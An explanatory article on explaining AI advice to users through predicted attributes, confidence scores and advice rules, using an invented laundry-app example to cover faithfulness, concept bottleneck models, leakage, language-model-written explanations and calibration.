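# Explaining AI advice by predicted attributes and confidence, without claiming to report the model's internal reasoning

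## What does such an explanation say, and what does it leave out?

Attribute-based explanation is a way of explaining an AI system's advice to the person who receives it. The system's model assigns human-readable properties to an input, such as a photograph, and the system bases its recommendation on them. The explanation gives the properties, the system's confidence in each, and the rule that leads from them to the recommendation. It contains no claim about the model's internal reasoning, meaning the computation that leads from its input to its output. The name is not standard. App designers, standards bodies and computer-vision researchers use different terms for roughly this kind of explanation.

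In an invented example, someone photographs a jumper with a laundry-advice app. The app's model outputs "wool" with a confidence of 0.82 and "dark dye" with a confidence of 0.90, and the app advises a cold hand wash. A short text below the advice reads: "Probably wool (82%), dark dye (90%). Wool can shrink and dark dye can run in warm water, so wash it by hand, cold." "Wool" and "dark dye" are predicted attributes, which are human-readable properties that a model assigns to an input. Confidence is the probability or score the system attaches to each attribute. The sentence about shrinking and running gives the advice rule, which turns predicted attributes and their confidence into a recommendation.

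The text contains three claims: that the model predicted wool and dark dye, that its confidences were 0.82 and 0.90, and that a cold hand wash is sensible for a garment with those properties. It leaves out how the model got from the pixels of the photo to "wool". The model may have responded to the texture of the knit, the way the sleeves hang, or something no shopper would think of.

Suppose it was the last of these. The developers trained the model on shop photographs in which one knitwear brand's label nearly always sat in the collar of a wool jumper. The model came to rely on the label and hardly responds to the knit. Engineers call this shortcut learning, and *Explainability*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning practice, lists it among the faults that developers use explanation tools to find. Every claim in the text on the phone is still true, since the model did output "wool", the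 system did attach 0.82 to it, and wool does shrink in warm water.

The three claims would still be true if the jumper were acrylic, because the model would still have made the prediction, even though the prediction was wrong. But a small change of wording can make them claim more. "This is wool, so wash it cold" makes a claim about the jumper instead of reporting the model's output. "The app is right 82 times in 100" is true only if the app is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. "The app recommended a cold wash because of the wool" is true only if the app computes its advice from the attribute, as a concept bottleneck model would, since it first predicts named attributes and then computes its final output from those alone. An app could instead learn the advice directly from the photo and print the wool rule beside it.

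### Input, predicted attribute, computation

A reader can check, to different degrees, the jumper in the photo, the word "wool" and whatever happened inside the model. People often confuse the three.

The user can see the photo, which is the input. "Wool" is harder to check because the model predicted it from pixels, without access to the fibres. A user who owns the jumper can sometimes find the fibre content on the care label, but someone looking at a second-hand listing probably cannot. Hardly anyone outside the development team can examine the computation, and the team itself may not understand much of it. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that an engineer can always print every weight and activation of a neural network. That would formally be a complete account, but nobody could understand it unless the problem was trivial.

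The user can't infer the model's reasoning from its output either. Sheh and Monteath compare a single decision to a single data point. Infinitely many functions pass through the point, and infinitely many explanations fit the decision, though only one matches the process that produced it. "It saw the ribbed knit" and "it saw the brand label" fit this one photo equally well. They add that an end user may be unable to tell an explanation drawn from the actual process from one that merely fits. Sheh and Monteath count an account as true only "to a particular level of abstraction", and a computation can be described accurately at several levels, so more than one explanation can be true. That doesn't help the user with the jumper, because the ribbed-knit explanation is false at every level if the model relied on the label.

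Their paper also distinguishes explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them. (They use "attributes" for anything the system observes in making its decision, which is broader than predicted attributes.) The jumper app explains both for the step from "wool" to cold water, provided that it does apply the rule it prints. It explains neither for the step from the photo to "wool", so the user doesn't learn even which part of the picture affected the prediction.

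The explanatory scope of an explanation is the set of conclusions it can support. The user can conclude from this one that a cold wash is sensible if the jumper is wool, but not that the app will recognise their other wool jumper, which has its label cut out. In the shortcut case, that second conclusion would be wrong.

### Faithful, plausible, justified

A designer who wanted to supply the missing claim would usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate process produces after the output. For example, once the app has output "wool", a second program could shade the cuffs in the photo to mark the pixels that mattered most. (This is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.) *Explainability* defines "post-hoc" more narrowly, as covering only explanations that come from observing a model from outside and not from its internals. That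 would exclude a shading program with access to the network's weights. The jumper app's own text need not be post-hoc on either definition, since it can simply copy the model's outputs, "wool" and 0.82, onto the screen. It would become post-hoc if a language model looked at the photo and the advice afterwards and made up a suitable reason.

The quality of an account of the model depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it accurately represents how the model behaves or computes. "The model recognised wool from the ribbed knit" is unfaithful if the model relied on the label. But it has high plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces or makes sense to its reader, whether or not it is faithful, because it would make sense to anyone who knits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg,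 along with the points that either property can occur without the other and that faithfulness comes in degrees. "The model relied on a small patch of pixels at the collar" would be faithful if the model did so, but most users would find it implausible and take it for a malfunction.

The danger lies in the combination of high plausibility and low faithfulness, because nothing about it looks wrong. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that developers can end up optimising post-hoc explanations for plausibility and so hide a flawed decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, names the sort of thing that stays hidden: spurious correlations and unsupported use of evidence. The brand label is a spurious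 correlation of just this type. A sentence about ribbed knit would cover it up. The app's actual text leaves it undiscovered, which is also a defect, though a smaller one. (How to measure faithfulness is a problem of its own, since researchers have to rely on indirect tests that can disagree.)

The app's text doesn't explain how the app got from the photo to "wool", so the question of whether it is faithful barely applies to that step. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) quotes a stricter view from the researcher Adrian Weller, that a faithful explanation must convey a true understanding "without hiding important details". By that standard the jumper text is true but incomplete, and whether it is faithful depends on whether the app's route from photo to "wool" is an important detail. It probably isn't for someone washing one jumper,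 as long as the app is usually right about jumpers like this one, but it plainly is for someone deciding whether to trust the app with a whole wardrobe, or for the developer who has to fix it.

The text offers a justification, which gives reasons why a result is right or acceptable rather than describing how the system computed it. For example, "Wool can shrink in warm water, so wash it cold" justifies the advice, and the reason would be just as good if the user had felt the sleeve and judged it to be wool.

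Hendricks, Akata and colleagues drew this distinction for computer vision in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016). They separated "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. For a picture of a water bird, "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, and "because it has red eyes" is justification. They built a system that generates justifications, which they thought might be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

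Their method shows how little such a sentence can reflect the model's computation. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five written descriptions. An image classifier with 84% accuracy supplied image features and a predicted species, and a language network learned to write a sentence from both. The network was trained to predict the next word of a human description, given the image and the species. It was also rewarded for whole sentences sampled from its output. The reward for a sentence *w* was R(*w*) = p(C | *w*), the probability that a separate text classifier assigns to the correct species C from the sentence alone. This reward favours details that distinguish the species. For example, "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" could equally describe a Laysan albatross, but mentioning the red eye helps rule the albatross out.

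So the objective rewards sentences for fitting the picture and for singling out the species, but not for matching how the image classifier reached its label. The language network receives the classifier's image features, so the two are connected. But the classifier could in principle have chosen "grebe" because of the water around the bird, and the sentence about the red eye would have earned the same reward. Also, the people who wrote the training descriptions were describing birds rather than explaining classifications. The method can still be a source of justifications, but nobody should read its "because" as a report on how the classifier reached its label.

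*Explainability* defines a justification as a narrative, composed after a decision, of how that decision is consistent with a set of rules. It compares justifications to the written reasons judges must give, which others can review even though judges could rarely reconstruct exactly how they made up their minds. It also notes that different justifications may support opposing decisions on the same inputs, which is a weakness regardless of how faithful they are. For example, "it's wool, so wash it by hand" and "it's wool, so use the machine's wool cycle" are both defensible and start from the same predicted attribute, though a reader can at least dispute the stated rule.

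The rule justifies the advice, but not the belief that the jumper is wool. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a distinction about scientific models that is useful here. A faithful explanation describes what a model does, but whether the model's output deserves belief depends on how well its past outputs have matched the world. Suppose the app truthfully supplied the missing claim: "wool, because of the brand label". The user would know exactly what the model relied on, but would still have to ask how often that brand's jumpers are wool. The missing claim can give the user a reason to doubt the prediction, but it can't replace a record of accuracy, and the confidence figure is informative only to the extent that such a record supports it.

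### What the design guidance recommends

Product designers commonly leave out the model's workings, and large companies recommend this in writing. In its machine-learning guidelines for app designers, as worded in September 2025, Apple describes an "attribution" as expressing the basis or rationale for a result "without explaining exactly how a model works". (This is unrelated to feature attribution.) For example, a book app that suggests thrillers might add "Because you've read mysteries". The guidelines appear to remain in use, since an Apple page for a developer session still linked to them in July 2026.

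Apple's example "Because you've read mysteries" refers to an observable input, something the user did and can remember doing, whereas "Because it's wool" in the jumper example refers to a model output that may be wrong. Apple also asks designers to keep attributions factual, and prefers "Because you've read nonfiction" to "Because you love nonfiction", since the latter implies a judgement about the person. In laundry advice, the same caution would favour "looks like wool" over "is wool".

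Apple's guidance on confidence doesn't favour the bare figure of 82% either. Apple tells designers to check that confidence values correspond to the quality of results before showing them, and usually to translate them into something people already understand. "97% match" beside a song doesn't give the listener enough information to choose, and "This is a good time to buy" works better in a travel app than a percentage. Numbers suit settings where people expect them, such as weather forecasts and polls. A designer who followed this advice strictly would keep the jumper app's attribute and rule but replace the number with "probably".

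Google is more willing to show the number, with warnings. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in the design guidebook from Google's PAIR (People + AI Research) team, recommends partial explanations, which intentionally leave out parts of a system's function that are unknown, highly complex or not useful. Its running example is an app that identifies plants, and one sample explanation reads "This plant is most likely poison oak because it has XYZ features". A separate kind of explanation, the confidence display, gives the certainty of a prediction "rather than stating why or how" the AI reached it, as in "Poison oak (80%)". Combining the two and adding a rule about not touching the plant would produce an explanation with the same form as the jumper text.

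But the plant sentence is ambiguous. "Because it has XYZ features" could mean that these features are good evidence of poison oak, which is a justification, or that the model relied on them. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Google describes an explanation that highlights which characteristics of the plant "led the model to label it". That is a claim about the model's workings, and a designer would need evidence to make it. The chapter does not distinguish between the two, so an app team could follow it in good faith and still publish ribbed-knit stories. Wikimedia offers a partial safeguard in its *machine assistance* guidance by asking designers to consider the data, the model and the application separately and decide what the user needs to know about each. It also suggests a confidence score for each prediction where that helps the user.

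The closest thing to an official standard is a set of four principles that Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for systems that need to be explainable. They acknowledge that not every system needs to be.

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the intended users can understand what it supplies.
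- Explanation accuracy: the explanation gives the true reason for an output "and/or" a true picture of the process behind it.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough.

Read literally, the "and/or" lets an explanation count as accurate if it correctly gives the reason for an output, even if it doesn't describe the process. The jumper text can meet that condition for the advice, provided that the app really applies its rule. It gives no reason for the prediction of wool, so there is nothing to assess there. Phillips and colleagues are not consistent about this, though. In their abstract, they call for explanations that correctly reflect "the system's process for generating the output", with no alternative, and they also refer to the process in their fuller discussion of the principle. The formal definition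 therefore supports a designer who wants to leave out the process and still meet NIST's principle, but some of the surrounding text does not.

In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so an app can be wrong about the wool and still explain its advice accurately. Under knowledge limits, they also say that a system should withhold its answer when its confidence is too low, and explain why. For example, a bird classifier might report that there is a bird in the picture but that the image is too poor to identify it. The jumper app could do the same with a blurred photo.

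Their report also includes an everyday explanation even less detailed than the jumper's, the US National Weather Service alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert consists of a condition and an instruction. Phillips and colleagues concede that it would not count as highly accurate on some measures, because it leaves out why the service declared the warning. They still consider the brevity appropriate, because a wide audience has to understand the alert and act on it quickly.

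## How is advice derived from predicted attributes, and which part of the system does the explanation describe?

Whether the jumper text accurately explains the advice depends on how the app computes the advice, which users can't see on their screens. Some apps compute the predicted attributes with their confidence (*a*) from the photo (*x*), and then compute the advice (*y*) from *a* alone. Others compute *y* directly from *x*, while a separate part of the system names some attributes to print beside it. In both cases, a language model may write the final text from a record of *a* and *y*, which could introduce further errors.

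### Advice computed from the attributes alone

Suppose a model *g* predicts the attributes, *a* = *g*(*x*), and a rule *r* written by the developers turns them into advice, *y* = *r*(*a*). For the jumper, *g* outputs 0.82 for wool and 0.90 for dark dye. Under the rule, the advice is hand washing if wool scores at least 0.7, and machine washing otherwise. The water should be cold if either wool or dark dye scores at least 0.7, and 40 °C otherwise. (Whether 0.7 is a sensible threshold depends on what the confidence means.) The jumper meets both conditions, so the app prints "wash it by hand, cold".

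An explanation that states these attributes and this rule is faithful to the advice step by construction, because the rule uses nothing else from the photo. Two photos with the same scores always get the same advice. The explanation does not describe how *g* works, and *g* may have relied on the brand label.

This design also lets the user correct the app. If the owner finds a care label marked "100% acrylic" and sets wool to 0, the app runs the rule again and recommends a machine wash, still in cold water because dark dye is still at 0.90. The owner learns that wool was the reason for washing by hand and that the dye alone was enough reason for cold water, which the original text left unclear.

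A model can also learn the rule. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave that name to networks that learn both steps. They call the attributes "concepts" and write the whole model as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where the learned function *f* replaces the handwritten *r*. To build one, they resize a layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit for each attribute, and during training they penalise the network whenever a unit disagrees with the human label for its attribute. Someone has to label the attributes in the training photos, but not in new ones.

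Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee x-rays and on birds. The x-ray model predicted ten properties that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then a four-level grade for arthritis. The bird model predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then one of 200 species. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models, which make the final prediction from the attributes alone, were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. Their root-mean-square error in the grade was between 0.42 and 0.44, against 0.44 for the ordinary network. On the birds they were less accurate, getting the species wrong between 19.9% and 24.3% of the time, depending on how they were trained, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

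A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that value, and *f* recomputes the grade. Simulated corrections of this kind improved accuracy substantially. Changing a value also yields explanations such as "if the model had not found the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis".

These claims describe the model rather than the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model can still use swelling to predict the grade, so "severe because of the swelling" would correctly describe the model's second step but would be medically wrong. A handwritten laundry rule is less prone to this problem because the developers can restrict it to cases where they know the reason, such as wool shrinking.

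A learned *f* may not be a rule that anyone could print, either. For the birds it was a single linear layer, which adds up weighted attribute scores, but for the x-rays it was a small three-layer network. An explanation could accurately list the ten values that went into that network, but it couldn't summarize in a sentence what the network did with them. Some systems show users an approximation instead. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that distils a neural network into a decision tree over readable attributes and shows the tree to the user. Because the tree imitates the network, the rule on a given branch could misdescribe what the network does for some inputs. The tool can also convert a rule written by the user into an equivalent network, and the rule on the screen is then the one that computes the output.

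### Leakage

Faithfulness by construction depends on a score called "wool" carrying only information about wool. When a network learns *f* and *g* together, its attribute scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe, and the final output can use it. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose that a jumper needs hand washing if it is wool or has beads sewn on, and that the app has an attribute for wool but none for beads. Training rewards the app for correct advice as well as for correct attributes, and it might arrive at these scores:

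| Jumper | What it needs | Wool score |
|---|---|---|
| Wool, beads | Hand wash | 0.97 |
| Wool, no beads | Hand wash | 0.82 |
| Acrylic, beads | Hand wash | 0.30 |
| Acrylic, no beads | Machine wash | 0.03 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "wool", the predicted attribute is correct in all four cases. The learned second step advises hand washing for any score of 0.2 or more, which is also correct in all four cases. A rule that used only the true fibre could get at most three right, because it couldn't tell the two acrylic jumpers apart. The app can get all four right because its wool score also encodes information about the beads.

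For the beaded acrylic jumper, the screen reads "Wool (30%), so wash it by hand". This message shows the score the app used and the rule it applied, but the 30% is not the chance that the jumper is wool. An owner who knows it's acrylic will set wool to 0, get the advice "machine wash", and lose the beads in the wash.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using attributes such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those attributes don't cover, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its attribute scores. If it does, a clinician who corrects the grade changes the recommendation in a way unrelated to the medical meaning of grade.

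Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. If the four kinds of jumper are equally common, the true fibre provides 0.31 bits about whether a jumper needs hand washing. The app's wool score provides 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine the answer. They call the excess 0.5 bits concepts-task leakage. They also look for interconcept leakage, in which the score for one attribute provides more information about another attribute than its true value would, such as when a wool score indicates the dye. In their experiments, these two measures were better than earlier ones at predicting how models respond to corrections.

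In their own demonstration, as in the jumper example, the correct answer is "yes" if either of two attributes is present. When training put little weight on predicting the attributes correctly, the scores for the first attribute resembled the final answer more than the attribute itself.

Leakage is easy to overlook because it tends to raise accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it classify a person as male. The paper's leakage test compares how well the learned attributes and the true attributes predict the final label, starting with those least correlated with the label. If the learned attributes predict it better, that indicates leakage. The bird results of Koh and colleagues are consistent with leakage. Their jointly trained model got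 19.9% of the species wrong, against about 24% when they trained the two steps separately, although its attributes were hardly more accurate (3.1% wrong against 3.4%). Leakage could explain some of that gain, but so could attributes that were slightly more accurate where it affected the species prediction.

The surest remedy is a hard bottleneck, in which developers train the two steps separately and pass only a yes or no for each attribute to the second. Parisini and colleagues consider such models leakage-free by definition. In the example, 0.30 becomes "not wool", and the score can no longer pass on information about the beads. But 0.71 and 0.97 both become "wool", so the advice can no longer depend on how confident the model was. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this fix ad hoc and proposes a stricter ideal, in which a representation is both sufficient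 (it holds all the information about its attribute) and minimal (it holds no other information). The wool scores in the table are sufficient but not minimal.

Milder remedies also follow from the causes that Parisini and colleagues identified. Developers can complete the list of attributes (here, by adding beads), give the attributes more weight in training, and choose a second step that suits the task. They can also represent each attribute by a single score rather than a vector of numbers. Concept embedding models use vectors to gain accuracy, but a vector has more room for hidden information.

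An app with a handwritten rule is less likely to have this problem. If the developers train *g* only to recognise fibres and dyes, nothing in the training rewards it for encoding information about beads in the wool score. The app will give the wrong advice for the beaded acrylic jumper, but the user can read that its rule covers only fibre and dye.

A low leakage score isn't always good news. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. A fourth model, ECBM, scored 0.002, which looks like the best result by far. It scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its attributes. An explanation that derived its output from those attributes would be false, whatever the leakage score. (These figures come from a single training run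 for each model. The estimates can also be unstable: Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that their stability depends on the choice of classifier that computes them.)

### Attributes named beside the advice

A system can also have one path from the photo to the advice, *y* = *h*(*x*), and another from the photo to the attributes, *a* = *g*(*x*). Koh and colleagues' comparison included a network of this kind, trained to predict the attributes as a side task. It had the lowest error of all on the birds, 16.2%, which is a reason to prefer it when accuracy matters most. Learning the attributes evidently helped the network learn the species. But changing a predicted attribute afterwards doesn't change the predicted species. If the jumper app worked this way, the owner could set wool to 0 and the app would still recommend a hand wash.

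Models that feed both the photo and the attributes into the last step, *y* = *f*(*x*, *a*), fall in between. Correcting an attribute can change the advice, but the photo can still influence the advice in ways the attributes don't record.

The bird-explanation system of Hendricks and colleagues reverses the order of a concept bottleneck. Its generator uses both the image and the predicted species, *a* = *k*(*x*, *y*), so the attributes in the sentence depend on the answer they are supposed to support. To represent a species, the researchers averaged a language network's internal state over the training sentences for that species, giving the generator a summary of how people describe such birds. Including the species can help the generator choose the right word, because with only the image it may mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow.

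The same information causes errors when the picture lacks the typical feature. In an invented example, 95% of birds of the predicted species have red eyes, only 10% of all birds do, and what is visible in the photo counts against a red eye by four to one. Someone who weighed this evidence correctly would put the chance of a red eye below 3% without knowing the species, and at 83% knowing it. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training pushes it in that direction. "Red eye" is then a sensible guess about the bird, but the sentence presents it as something visible in the picture.

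The training reward adds to the problem because it depends only on the sentence, so "red eye" can receive the same reward even when the eye isn't visible. If the image classifier picks the wrong species, the generator may tend to mention that species' typical attributes, and the sentence will seem to confirm the mistake. In the extreme case, a baseline built by Hendricks and colleagues received only the species and wrote the same sentence for every picture of that species.

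A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017), addresses explanations that mention attributes missing from the picture. In one example, the earlier system mentioned an "orange beak" for a photo of a pigeon guillemot with a black beak. The new system generates 100 candidate sentences and breaks each into phrases such as "black beak". An existing localisation model searches the picture for each phrase and returns a region with a score for the match. A "phrase-critic" network then combines the phrases, regions and scores into a single score for the sentence.

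The critic learned from true descriptions and from copies with a colour or size changed, such as "black head" in place of "red head". Descriptions of other species were often too obviously wrong to teach it much. The system chooses among the candidates by both the critic's score and fluency, because the critic alone would accept a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice.

On 100 random test images, 85% of the attributes that the new system named matched the picture, against 79% when the researchers chose sentences by fluency alone. But the critic checks the sentence only against the picture, so even a perfect critic couldn't show whether the classifier had used the red eye.

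### A language model that puts a record into words

A template with blanks is enough to produce the jumper text, but developers may want more natural or varied wording. The app can then collect its results in a record *d* (wool 0.82, dark dye 0.90, the rule, the advice) and have a language model *L* turn it into a text, *t* = *L*(*d*). The language model adds a layer to whichever design produced the record, and a text that keeps to the record can be no more faithful than the record is.

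Sadia, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *OmicSync*, use such a record to explain how a model sorts small spots in a tissue sample into regions, such as blood vessels. For each spot, their system fills an "evidence dictionary" with six items:

- the predicted region and the confidence in it
- the runner-up and the margin between the two
- the weights that the model gave to gene activity, proteins and the microscope image
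- the variation in those weights when the model repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off
- the top features from the most heavily weighted source, such as particular genes
- the regions of the five nearest spots

The dictionary is the only structured input to the language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt instructs the model not to add genes, proteins, citations or biological claims of its own.

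Sadia and colleagues automatically checked 200 texts, five for each of 40 spots. When they asked for a plain justification, the texts mentioned every gene or protein named in the dictionary. A prompt with five fixed steps did as well on this measure and also got the neighbouring spots right in 97.5% of cases, compared with 70% across all five kinds of prompt. The gene and protein measure is the share of supplied names that appear in the text, so it can't show whether the language model followed the instruction to add nothing. A text that mentions all the supplied names and invents two more still scores 100%.

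One of their published examples suggests that it sometimes didn't. For a spot in a tonsil sample with extra protein measurements, the text claims that the protein signal "enables unambiguous myeloid identification that the standard tonsil panel cannot achieve". None of the six items describes the standard panel. Sadia and colleagues support the comparison with data from both samples, but those data weren't in the dictionary. The confidence in the predicted region was also only 39.6%, which is a strange basis for "unambiguous". (Their automatic check on tone can pass such a text, because it compares the wording with the variation in the weights and not with the confidence in the region.)

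In another prompt, they ask the language model whether the prediction would still hold without its top features. The language model answers from the dictionary, which has no results from rerunning the tissue model without those features, so its answer is a guess about the tissue model's behaviour, even if it quotes every figure correctly.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether a language model can keep to its record and whether it can make up for a missing one. They used data on 39,239 consumer loans to build two models that predict default from 24 features, and they ranked the features by their contribution to each prediction. For one model, the ranking came from SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides a prediction among its inputs using a formula from game theory.

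When the researchers gave three language models the ranking and asked for it back, 2,999 of 3,000 outputs contained only valid feature names, in the right order. The one faulty output turned "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" into "Months". This is impressive, but the task was close to copying because the models only had to return a list of names. The tonsil example suggests that language models may stray further in free prose.

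Geng and colleagues also tested the language models without the ranking, supplying only the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the actual outcome. When asked for the four most important features, the models named between 6% and 23% of them on average. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 17% on average. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the models' averages to between 18% and 52%.

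The three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer the newest, but a better one would have the same problem, because nothing in its input describes how the loan model weighs the features. Geng and colleagues suspect that the language models relied on general ideas about what matters in lending, which would produce plausible reasons that have little to do with the loan model. A jumper app that sent a language model only the photo and the advice, and asked for the reason, would risk getting the same kind of answer.

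Some records contain feature attributions instead of predicted attributes. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) explain recommendations of hotels, films and restaurants this way. A language model first extracts users' preferences and items' features from old reviews, and the system groups these phrases into readable clusters. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses the clusters to predict whether a user will like an item. SHAP scores each cluster's contribution to the prediction, and a language model turns the largest contributions into a sentence. Their ideal sentence would recommend a hotel "because it has a well-equipped gym, and exercise is important to you".

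FIRE's sentence resembles the jumper text but makes a stronger claim. In the jumper text, "Wool (82%)" reports a model output. FIRE's sentence mentions the gym because SHAP gave it a large share of the prediction, and Sani and colleagues present such sentences as reflecting the model's actual decision logic. That claim depends on how accurate the attribution is, and attribution methods have flaws.

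Putting the attributions into words creates more problems. SHAP gives one number to the gym and another to the wish for exercise, but the language model is prompted to write a sentence connecting a need with a feature, so the connection may come from the language model. One failed explanation that Sani and colleagues show matches an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms to a guest's expectations of convenient dining. Their algorithm also selects contributions by absolute size and, as published, passes on the descriptions without the signs, so a feature that counted against the hotel could appear among the reasons for it.

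*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes a similar system for power faults and building energy that records the direction of each influence. It also prompts the language model to comment on possible biases, but the attributions provide little basis for doing so.

It's hard to tell from the published tests how faithful FIRE's sentences are to XGBoost. Sani and colleagues check whether a sentence names the right need and feature by comparing it with the review that the user wrote. For hotels, the sentences matched the need in 56% of cases and the feature in 24%, better than the other systems tested. A match shows that the sentence fits the user, but it doesn't show that the sentence describes what XGBoost did.

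### The jumper under each design

Suppose that three apps all print the sentence "We recommend a hand wash because we identified your jumper as wool (82%)".

The first app uses the handwritten rule. The sentence is true of its advice step, because the wool score alone determines whether the app recommends hand or machine washing.

In the second app, one network learned washing advice directly from photos, and another predicts the fibre. The advice network may have responded to the tissue paper around the jumper, because shop photos often show expensive knitwear in tissue paper. The jumper may well be wool, the fibre network did output 0.82, and hand washing does suit wool, but the "because" in the explanation is false. The developers could fix this by writing "We recommend a hand wash. Your jumper looks like wool (82%), and hand washing suits wool." If they used a generator that starts from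 the advice, as in the bird system, even "looks like wool" would be doubtful. The generator might write "wool" for a cotton jumper because most hand-wash garments in its training data were wool.

The third app has a language model write the sentence from a record. If the record comes from the handwritten rule, the sentence is as true as in the first app, unless the language model adds something like "as the chunky ribbed knit shows". The record contains nothing about how the app recognised wool. If the record comes from the two separate networks and lists wool as the reason for the advice, the sentence will be false even if the language model copies the record perfectly.

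Nobody can tell these apps apart by reading the sentence. A button for correcting "wool" would help if the app then recomputed its advice. The app with the handwritten rule would switch from hand wash to machine wash, while the app with two separate networks would give the same advice as before.

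## What does the stated confidence mean, and how should it change the advice?

A user can take "wool (82%)" to mean "right about 82 times in 100" only if the app is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(the prediction is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

No finite number of jumpers can confirm this for every value of *p*, so developers group predictions with similar confidence and compare averages. Suppose the developers of the laundry app collect 200 garments that the app labelled "wool" and read the care labels:

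| Mean confidence | Garments | Actually wool | Share that is wool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of garments in each row: (100 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.12 + 40 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.096. The app is overconfident in all three rows. For example, garments marked 82% are wool only 70% of the time.

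A low ECE doesn't prove that the figure is useful. Since 151 of the 200 garments are wool, an app that printed 75.5% beside every garment would have an ECE of zero, but the figure wouldn't help anyone tell wool from acrylic. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. ECE also depends on how the developers divide the rows, and it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

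The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The app in the table and the app that always prints 75.5% both score about 0.185. An app that printed 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 in the three rows would score 0.175, because its figures would be calibrated and would also vary with the chance of being right.

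### Why a raw score is not yet a probability

The last layer of an image classifier produces a number for each fibre, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of fibre *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Nothing in the formula ties these scores to how often the classifier is right, even though they look like probabilities. Guo and colleagues suggest why they are often too high. Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a score close to 1. Once the network classifies nearly all its training photos correctly, it can still do better on this objective by making its scores more extreme. High scores suit the training photos, where the network is nearly always right, but it gives equally high scores on new photos, where it is right less often. In their tests, a 110-layer network that sorted small photos into 100 categories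 had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older, less accurate five-layer network.

Their preferred correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. A *T* above 1 makes the scores less extreme. The developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled photos kept out of training.

For a choice between "wool" and "not wool", a score of 0.82 corresponds to a difference of 1.52 between the two logits. Dividing that difference by *T* = 1.8 gives 0.84, which lowers the score to 0.70. The same *T* turns 0.95 into 0.84 and 0.65 into 0.59, reducing the ECE in the table from 0.096 to about 0.01. In practice, the developers would fit *T* on one set of garments and check it on another. Guo and colleagues got similar improvements on real data. The ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network, and from 9.2% to 1.9% for a classifier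 of the bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used.

Temperature scaling never changes which fibre has the highest score, so the predicted attribute and the accuracy stay the same. The advice can still change. The corrected score is 0.699 to three decimal places, just under the 0.7 threshold in the app's handwritten rule, so the app would recommend machine washing instead of hand washing.

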